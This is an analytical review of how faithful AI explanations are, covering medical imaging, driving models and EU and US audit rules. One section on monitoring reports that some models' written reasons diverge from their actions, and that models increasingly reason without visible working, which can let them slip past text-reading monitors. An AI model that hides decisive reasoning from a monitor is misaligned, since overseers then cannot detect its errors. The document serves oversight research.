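Some driving models write out their reasons before planning a path, so researchers can compare the reasons with both the road and the path. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models yes/no questions about driving decisions, such as whether to turn on the headlights. On questions about bad weather, Moondream 2B answered 80.2% correctly for night scenes but only 36.6% for clear daytime scenes. It tended to answer "Yes" whatever the conditions, which is usually correct when the scene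 calls for caution.

The researchers then added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes. The models changed between 13% and 39% of their answers, depending on the model. Gangisetty and colleagues consider these rates too low, but some answers should stay the same, and the figures don't show how many should have changed.

Their observations on written explanations are more useful to a monitor. In the failures they examined, the wrong explanations mostly relied on general safety rules or nonexistent hazards, such as a wet road, while the right ones cited visible features of the scene. A monitor that reads only text could flag an explanation that mentions nothing specific, but it couldn't detect that a wet road was invented. Because these observations come from selected failures, they don't establish how often either pattern occurs.

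Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasons that three driving models give match the paths they plan. They removed an object that the model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that what the models write about objects depends on the image. But the planned path did not always follow the new reasoning. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it occurs.

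Another test checked whether a model's planned path ended on the same side, left or right, as the move described in its reasoning. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, with matches in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1. The test may understate how often their reasoning and paths agree, because their reasoning often describes a small nudge within the lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started.

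Editing the reasoning to change its meaning affected the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did. For Alpamayo-1.5, the model that responded most consistently to these edits, the effect was 14% to 19% as large. Approving the reasoning therefore does not necessarily mean approving the manoeuvre, so a monitor should also check the planned path.

The reverse mismatch is more dangerous. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the image altered Alpamayo-R1's actions but not its stated reasons, in some cases causing collisions. A monitor that read only those reasons would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

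All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. The driving studies that tested models directly used recorded or edited scenes, and none of the studies in this section examined a monitor in use on the road, in a factory or in a surveillance control room. The studies therefore can't show how many dangerous decisions a monitor would catch in those settings, or how long staff would keep responding to its false alarms.

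### Reasoning that never appears in the text

This monitoring also depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. It finds, for example, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

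A person can judge in a second or two whether a worker is standing beside a machine. The maths results make it unsafe to assume that a model must write out such a quick judgement to make it, though they don't show how VLMs handle pictures. The log may still have determined the factory model's answer even if the model's reasoning never mentions it.

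## How explanations affect the people who use them

A faithful explanation helps oversight only if the person who reads it responds correctly. If a heat map shows that a model relied on a chest drain and the doctor accepts the answer anyway, the patient is no better off. Faithfulness scores can't measure how people respond to explanations because they test only the model. Lotfinia and colleagues compared models with three radiologists, but comparisons like this can't measure it either, because they score the models and the radiologists separately.

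### Four outcomes

Studies of users measure at least four outcomes, and an explanation can improve some while making others worse:

- Trust is how much users say they believe in the model or would rely on it.
- Agreement is how often a user's final answer matches the model's.
- Accuracy is how often the user's final answer is correct.
- Error detection is how often users reject the model's answer when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance.

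*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased trust. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) reports that three doctors accepted diagnoses more often when they read a language model's explanations, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. Explanations that persuaded people to accept every answer, right or wrong, would produce both results.

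Suppose a model answers yes/no questions about pneumothorax and is right on 80 of 100 films. The table shows how many films a doctor gets right with and without an explanation.

| What the doctor sees | Model right (80 films) | Model wrong (20 films) | All 100 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Answer and explanation | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The explanation raises the doctor's accuracy by 4 points and agreement with the model from 72 films to 84, but the doctor catches only 8 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. At another hospital, where the model is right on only half the films, the explanation would lower the doctor's accuracy from 70% to 65% if the doctor accepted the model's correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as here.

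### Heat maps and example films

In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each. Two cases came without AI. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one, and about half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

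Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with heat maps. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The difference between those two drops was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), so the heat maps may have helped somewhat but are unlikely to have offset most of the loss.

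The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its explanation maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told reporters that the team had expected clinicians to notice, according to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist. The maps showed the fault, as a faithful map should, but that did not ensure that clinicians recognized it. A clinician who sees a bright patch over bone may conclude that the map is imprecise rather than that the model is wrong.

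*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall as evidence that explanations can be counterproductive. But accuracy fell further without the heat maps, so the study supports only the weaker claim that the maps do little to protect people from a bad model.

In a 2024 study in Radiology, Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. They showed 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

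| Advice | Box on the film | Typical film |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Incorrect | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Only the difference for correct advice was statistically clear. Two of the films showed a pneumothorax, which physicians diagnosed in 297 of 313 readings (95%) when they received correct advice but in only 26 of 115 (23%) when the advice was wrong. Physicians viewed each film before the advice appeared but did not record a diagnosis then, so the study can't show how many would have missed the pneumothorax anyway.

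The boxes also led physicians to accept advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, yet physicians did not rate them as clearly more useful than the typical films. People may not notice how an explanation affects them, which is a problem for studies such as *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025). That study gave radiologists a VLM's full written reasoning and measured how much time it saved and what they thought of it. The radiologists also rated the statement that the AI had not biased them towards incorrect conclusions, which they could not easily judge.

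In Prinster and colleagues' study, no model produced the advice, and radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical films that served as explanations. These explanations could be plausible but not faithful, because there was no model for them to be faithful to, so the experiment measured only how persuasive they were.

### Written explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared written explanations with visual ones. They asked 623 people without medical training to classify 12 skin photographs as melanoma or harmless moles, with and without AI help. The AI was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points.

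| What the AI provided | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. They did best overall because the AI was right five times out of six. With effects of this size, they beat showing the prediction alone only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A model can exceed that accuracy on average and still fall far below it for one condition, like the two VLMs in Kale and Bajwa's study that missed every pneumothorax.

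A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a VLM, wrote the explanations. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's reasons and wrote text supporting whatever the classifier predicted. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues note that the explanations rarely included invented features but often applied diagnostic criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly, which a lay person would find hard to dispute.

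The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. They benefited from the AI whether or not it was right, and Xu and colleagues call them resilient, but they had few correct answers for wrong advice to change. In both groups, seeing the AI's suggestion before making a first decision led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

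*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4. The researchers gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, each with at least one CT or MRI image, and assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The last column shows how often the radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong. A range means that the rate depended on whether the explanation was also wrong.

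| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Gain over no AI (points) | Followed wrong diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 25.0–30.6 |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65 (first choice) | 2.5 | 63.3–80.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30.4 |

Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who had little or no explanation (last column). This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who read the reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when it contained errors (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), so they do not seem to have been screening it closely.

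Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage for radiologists remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer significant when the comparison included only cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though that left fewer cases in which the format could matter. The clearest result for error detection was the harm done by the ranked list. Doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, but seeing five named options may have made it harder to think of others.

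Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer text questions about skin disease, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers then separated two abilities that the average combines:

- When a physician was wrong and the model right, the physician adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases.
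- When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases.

The second figure depended heavily on the citations. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) when they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support. Citations were still informative on average, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others.

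Language models seem to help clinicians overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians who used them outperformed those who didn't on several diagnostic measures, though the effects varied and there was a substantial risk of publication bias.

### Quality scores for people who can't see the image

A blind person who asks a VLM about a photograph can't compare the explanation with the image, as a radiologist can with a film. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such users two scores along with the explanation.

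Visual fidelity measures whether the text matches the picture. A language model turns the explanation into yes/no questions about visual details, and a VLM answers them from the image:

visual fidelity = details confirmed / details checked

Contrastiveness measures whether the text favours the model's answer over the alternatives. The software masks any mention of the possible answers, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one:

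contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all possible answers

In one example, a VLM's answer for the time of day in a photograph was noon, but the correct answer was afternoon. The evidence in its explanation was a clock and the shadows. A verifier confirmed half the details in the explanation, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation's support was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost nothing for the other options, so contrastiveness was about 0.57. The product of the two scores, 0.29, is a reason to doubt the answer.

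He and colleagues tested how well the scores track correctness by subtracting the average score of wrong answers from that of right ones. Across three VLMs and three sets of questions, the difference was 0.161 for the product of the scores and 0.100 for the best older measure. For visual fidelity alone it was 0.106, hardly better than the best older measure.

The product worked best on A-OKVQA (0.301), which has multiple-choice questions about everyday pictures. On VizWiz, whose questions come from blind and low-vision people, it averaged only 0.056, and for GPT-4o it was −0.082, so wrong answers scored higher than correct ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to an answer key that rejects valid answers, but the evidence is still weakest for blind and low-vision people, whom the scores are meant to help.

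In the user study, crowd workers judged whether a VLM's answer was right without seeing the image. On A-OKVQA, showing them the product score with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points, compared with showing the explanation alone. Random scores did not produce these gains. The analysis excluded "unsure" replies, so some of the improvement could reflect a change in which questions people chose to answer.

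Relabelling the scores as general "AI confidence" made little difference, which suggests that people responded to the number rather than its meaning. In effect, they received a useful second opinion from a model that could see the picture, but it did not show what determined the first model's answer. For example, MedGemma's sentence about the pleural line could score 1 for visual fidelity even if the model's "Yes" came entirely from the wording of the question.

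### Deciding a case and approving a system

In most of these studies, participants decide one case at a time. An auditor decides whether a hospital should use the system, and can look for patterns across many cases. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing what drove a model's correct and incorrect predictions. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study each saw three biased predictions and did not act on the highlighted bones in the heat maps, but an auditor who sorted hundreds of those maps by patient age might notice them.

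Auditors may do no better, however. The closest evidence is from *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), which asked 83 lay people to judge a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, slightly worse than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

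All participants saw the same eight predictions, but some also saw accurate but irrelevant details, such as charts of the candidate's grades. Those who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and followed it more often when it was wrong. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least detail noted a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two groups. No one correctly described how the model worked. Professional auditors would have more training and could ask for results by race, but an audit report also tends to contain many accurate details that are irrelevant to the decision.

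Reader studies also make AI errors unusually common so that there are enough to analyse. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on one in six of the photographs shown to lay participants. In Prinster and colleagues' study, it was wrong on one in four of the films shown to physicians. People who see an error once in 200 cases may check less carefully.

Researchers could test the effect of explanations directly by giving auditors several models, some with a planted shortcut such as reliance on chest drains, and showing explanations to only half the auditors. The researchers would then count how many faulty models each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected.

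## Legal requirements and proposed audit standards

Lawmakers and standards bodies have already written rules on explanations. The most detailed are in the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. It requires that people can interpret the output of a high-risk system, but it sets no numerical test of whether an explanation is faithful. The main US and international documents don't set one either, so auditors have to choose a test themselves and defend the choice.

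### What the EU AI Act asks for

*High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first is through Annex I, which lists product laws such as the Medical Devices Regulation. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product regulated by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure. Software that helps diagnose pneumothorax would normally be high-risk through Annex I.

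Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and what could reduce it. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The phrase "where applicable" seems to allow systems with no explanation feature.

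Article 13 also requires the instructions to be correct. If a provider writes that a heat map shows what the answer was based on, and removal tests show otherwise, an auditor could argue that the instructions break this rule. This may be the closest the article comes to requiring faithfulness, but it is an interpretation that the article does not spell out.

The rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, concerns the people who supervise the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

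- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system

A heat map could be one of these interpretation tools, but it could also worsen automation bias. In Prinster and colleagues' study, boxes on the film led physicians to accept advice faster whether or not it was right. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data governance, so giving doctors heat maps does not replace testing the model.

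Providers would put evidence about explanations in the technical documentation described in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. They must describe the system's general logic, assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret its output, and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. They must also include dated and signed test reports. A provider that relied on heat maps to comply with Article 13 might have to justify choosing a deletion score with a grey baseline. But Annex IV doesn't specify a metric for explanations, so a provider might instead report only that radiologists found the maps convincing.

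Technical standards could eventually fill this gap. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and then listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

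### Who has a right to an explanation

Research papers often describe a broad EU right to explanation. For example, Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, write that EU regulations created a "right to algorithmic explanations" for anyone whose data an algorithm processes. The right in the AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, is much narrower. It applies only if:

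- a deployer made a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output
- the system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III, but not in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights
- no other EU law already provides the right, and no legal exception applies

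The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These explain the decision, but not necessarily the model. A hospital might meet the requirement by stating that the software flagged the film, a radiologist confirmed the finding, and the doctors chose treatment because of it. That statement would not show whether the software flagged the film because of the lung or the chest drain.

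Article 86 does not cover a chest X-ray assistant that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since such devices fall under Annex I. However, a system can fall under both Annex I and Annex III, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Article 86 might therefore cover an assistant that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, even if it does not cover the same software when it only helps a radiologist read films.

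Small differences in purpose can affect how a preventive care system is classified. In the European Commission's examples, a system that assesses whether someone is eligible for a screening such as a mammogram is high-risk under Annex III. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside that part of Annex III, under certain conditions.

Article 86 does not cover most safety components. It excludes systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, which includes safety components used in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Safety components of machines are high-risk under Annex I instead. The factory model that assesses whether a machine can start would probably be one, because the amended definition includes components intended to prevent or mitigate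 risks to people's health and safety. If the model wrongly output "Safe to start" and a worker was injured, the worker would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless the system also had a use listed elsewhere in Annex III.

Some people have a separate right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right in Article 86 matters only when Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR do not already provide such a right. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help a patient whose doctor also read the film.

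### Which rules apply in December 2026

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The table gives the dates in the amended text, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV, for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
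| Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV, for Annex I products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the article already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then.

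A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy an X-ray assistant in 2029 that has never had to comply with Article 13. Developers update VLMs often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant.

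The rules for medical devices may also change again. The European Commission had proposed exempting devices from most of the Act, but the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, an analysis by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The final law requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws protect people equally well, so that it can limit duplicate requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing overlap between the AI Act and the device rules, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants medical institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

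Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

### US and international guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it analyses medical images. US law exempts some other software if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption doesn't cover image analysis, so a developer can't avoid FDA regulation by adding an explanation to an X-ray assistant.

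In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as how clearly appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. Because this definition concerns comprehension, an unfaithful explanation can still meet it.

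The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices makes recommendations for the whole life of a product, including how to describe the model, its performance and its limitations to users. It sets no minimum score for faithfulness, and FDA guidance is not binding.

FUTURE-AI, a guideline for AI in healthcare with 117 contributors, published in the BMJ in 2025, recommends asking users whether they need explanations and, if so, what kind. It then recommends that developers test quantitatively whether the explanations are correct, and study how they affect users' satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance. This usefully separates faithfulness from the effects on users, but the guideline doesn't specify which test to use or what score counts as a pass.

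ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification published in 2025, describes methods for explaining AI systems and gives guidance on which objectives each suits. Its stated scope does not include a numerical test of faithfulness. A supplier that claims to follow it may have chosen a sensible type of explanation, but the auditor still needs evidence that the explanation is faithful to the audited model.

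### Agarwal's three requirements

Agarwal proposes requirements that could become numerical tests, but leaves the numbers open. The first, modality influence, is that an explanation should change when removing a modality changes the model's output:

change in explanation ≥ α × change in output − β

Suppose removing the film lowers P(Yes) from 0.9 to 0.2, a change of 0.7. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the heat map must change by at least 0.6 on whatever scale the auditor uses to compare maps. A map that stays the same fails because it does not show that the answer depended on the film.

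However, the formula requires only that suitable values of α and β exist, and for probabilities they always do. A probability can't change by more than 1, so if β equals α, the right-hand side is never above zero, and even a heat map that never changes will pass. The formula also sets no upper limit on how much the explanation can change. Agarwal wants the explanation to stay the same when removing the film has no effect, but a map that changed completely would still pass.

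The second requirement, synergistic faithfulness, includes tests of sufficiency and necessity. Keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing only those parts should change it substantially. An explanation must pass both tests for every modality.

This can penalise correct explanations. In the earlier example of a redundant film and note, removing either one lowered the score only from 0.9 to 0.8. If the auditor requires a fall of at least 0.2, a correct explanation fails the necessity test for both inputs. A correct heat map also fails if the model ignores the film, because the map is blank and removing nothing can't change the output. But a map that highlights the entire film passes both tests for the image whenever the film matters. An auditor would therefore need to limit the size of the highlighted area and remove redundant evidence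 from both inputs together.

The third requirement, unified stability, is that explanations should change little when the input changes slightly. In Agarwal's example, a model gives the same caption for two nearly identical pictures of a white dog beside a bicycle, but the explanation ranks the concepts behind the caption differently. For the altered picture, "memes" scores higher than "puppy" or "labrador". Such an explanation is hard to trust. However, stability alone proves little, because a method that produces the same map for every input is also perfectly stable.

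The requirements are still a useful list of what to check. To turn them into a standard, someone would have to set the constants before the audit and show that the checks reject known bad explanations, such as blank, random and fully highlighted maps.

### Comparing the proposals

Ding and colleagues suggest keeping logs of their counterfactual tests, including the prompts, random seeds, edited areas and judges' reasons. The logs would fit well among the test reports that Annex IV requires.

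Logs let an auditor find mistakes in the test itself that a final score would not show. For instance, the published instructions for the language model are to alter only one key element of a picture, but one of their examples changes a male firefighter into a woman and also replaces the fire hose with a cello. If such an edit changed the tested model's answer, nobody could tell which alteration was responsible.

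The table compares Agarwal's requirements and these logs with two proposals from earlier sections. Hasić and colleagues use modality profiles to select cases, and Lotfinia and colleagues swap images to test whether answers depend on the film.

| Proposal | Evidence required | Access needed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal's requirements | Changes in outputs and explanations after removals and small edits | Answer probabilities, plus whatever the explanation method needs, often weights | Correct explanations of redundant evidence, and bad explanations if the limits are loose |
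| Logs of counterfactual tests | A record of each edit, both replies and the judge's reasons | Text output and an image editor | Causes that the explanation never mentions |
| Modality profiles | Unusual contributions from image and text, compared with a reference group | Answer probabilities and programs that edit images and text | Shortcuts that are common in the reference group or leave the contributions unchanged |
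| Image swaps before approval | Changes in answers after same-label and opposite-label swaps | Text output and labelled films | Which feature of the film mattered, and whether the explanation is faithful |

Image swaps are a sensible first step because they need few resources and the least access. Logs are useful with all the tests. Modality profiles are better suited to monitoring after approval than to approval itself, since they are meant to find cases for people to review.

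### A worked audit

The following audit of a chest X-ray assistant is an illustration, not an adopted standard, and its results are invented. The assistant receives an X-ray and a short referral note. It reports whether the X-ray shows a pneumothorax, highlights a region and gives a one-sentence reason. The auditor can change the inputs and see the answer probabilities, but has no access to the weights.

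The audit starts with the supplier's claim that when the assistant correctly answers "Yes" for an adult at this hospital, the heat map marks a region that the answer depended on. The auditor records the software version, prompt and tests in advance, and sets a pass mark of at most 10% failures overall and in each subgroup. The sample is 300 films, each from a different patient and each correctly answered "Yes".

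**2. The auditor tests whether the image matters** by replacing each film with another patient's and removing any mention of pneumothorax from the note. When the new film also shows a pneumothorax, 9% of the answers change. When it shows neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, 85% change, so the answers do depend on the film. But when it shows a drain without a pneumothorax, only 50% change. A drain alone seems to be enough for many "Yes" answers, which is a fault in the assistant whether or not its heat maps are faithful.

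**3. Test the heat map against a random control.** The auditor blacks out the highlighted region and records the fall in P(Yes), then does the same for 19 randomly placed regions of the same size and shape within the chest. The map passes on that film only if hiding the highlighted region causes the largest fall. A randomly placed highlight would pass one time in 20. The note stays edited throughout so that its text can't keep the answer at "Yes". If the map highlights a drain and the answer depended on that drain, the map should pass, because it correctly shows what the model relied on, even though the drain is a bad reason for the answer.

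**4. The auditor repeats the tests with another baseline and another judge.** The auditor replaces the same regions with realistic healthy tissue instead of black rectangles. To test the written reasons, the auditor edits the feature each one cites and has two language models judge the same new replies. Radiologists check a sample of the edits and judgments.

**5. Report failures by subgroup.** The table shows how often the heat map failed.

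| Subgroup | Films | Failures with black rectangles | Failures with healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 240 | 12 (5%) | 17 (7%) |
| No drain | 60 | 18 (30%) | 21 (35%) |
| All | 300 | 30 (10%) | 38 (13%) |

The heat maps just meet the overall pass mark when the test uses black rectangles, but fail it when the test uses healthy tissue. In the group without drains, they fail both versions. The 95% confidence interval for the 30% figure runs from about 20% to 43%, so the high failure rate in this group is unlikely to be due to chance. These patients are untreated, and a missed pneumothorax is most dangerous for them. The auditor would reject the claim and report all six figures.

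Other subgroups could be defined by age, sex, the type of X-ray machine or the size of the pneumothorax. The auditor should choose them in advance, because a search through dozens of subgroups will usually turn up a few bad results by chance.

If the first judge finds that 8% of the written reasons fail and the second finds 14%, the auditor should call that part of the audit inconclusive, since the verdict depends on the judge. A confidence interval for one judge's score would not reveal this, because it covers variation in the results with one setup but leaves out the uncertainty about which setup to trust. When Ding and colleagues changed the extractor and judge but kept the FLUX.1 image editor, the 95% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Flash's two scores did not overlap.

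### How much 300 cases can prove

Even if the auditor had found no failures in 300 films, the true failure rate might not be zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is (1 − p)^300. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. The table gives the exact limits for several sample sizes.

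| Cases with no failures | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if the method had no failures on the 60 films without drains, its failure rate in that group could therefore still be nearly 5%. With one failure in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need 473 cases to bring it back to 1%.

Films from the same patient may not be independent. If the 300 films came from 100 patients, and the assistant always did equally well or badly on all of a patient's three films, the sample would be equivalent to only 100 independent cases and the limit would be about 3%. The calculation also assumes that future films resemble the tested ones and that the test detects every failure. If a judge overlooks half of the failures, a true rate of 2% will look like 1%.

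### Approving a system without explanations

Some researchers would judge a system by its results instead of its heat maps. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to explain individual decisions reliably, and recommend rigorous validation instead. Medicine has long accepted drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, as long as trials showed they were safe and effective. Many heat maps fail tests of faithfulness, and even accurate ones may not help doctors notice a biased model, which strengthens the case for relying on validation.

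Outcome tests can reveal shortcuts that good average results hide, but auditors need to know which groups to compare. For example, comparing films with and without drains shows that the classifier did worse on those without them. Explanations offer limited help in choosing the groups. Adebayo and colleagues found them ineffective for discovering shortcuts that nobody suspected, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem by reviewing errors.

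Outcome testing has more serious limits when cases are rare or conditions change. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, a hospital needs about 3,000 independent cases without an error, and it may never see that many patients with a rare disease. A model that relies on drains could also do well on a ward and badly in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted one. Swaps and edited films can reveal that risk before the model moves to the new department. Both methods test the model's behaviour, however, and work whether or not it provides explanations.

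The strongest reason to test explanations is that doctors act on them. If a product displays a heat map, the hospital is approving the map too, so an outcome test should measure the decisions of doctors who see it. A supplier that claims the map is faithful needs separate evidence, because an outcome test wouldn't show that.

It seems reasonable to approve a system that offers no explanations if it performs well across relevant subgroups, passes intervention tests and is monitored after approval. Article 13 appears to allow this, provided deployers can still interpret the output. In the worked audit, switching off the heat map would remove a misleading feature, but the assistant would still rely on chest drains. The hospital would need to know how often the assistant misses a pneumothorax in patients without a drain.
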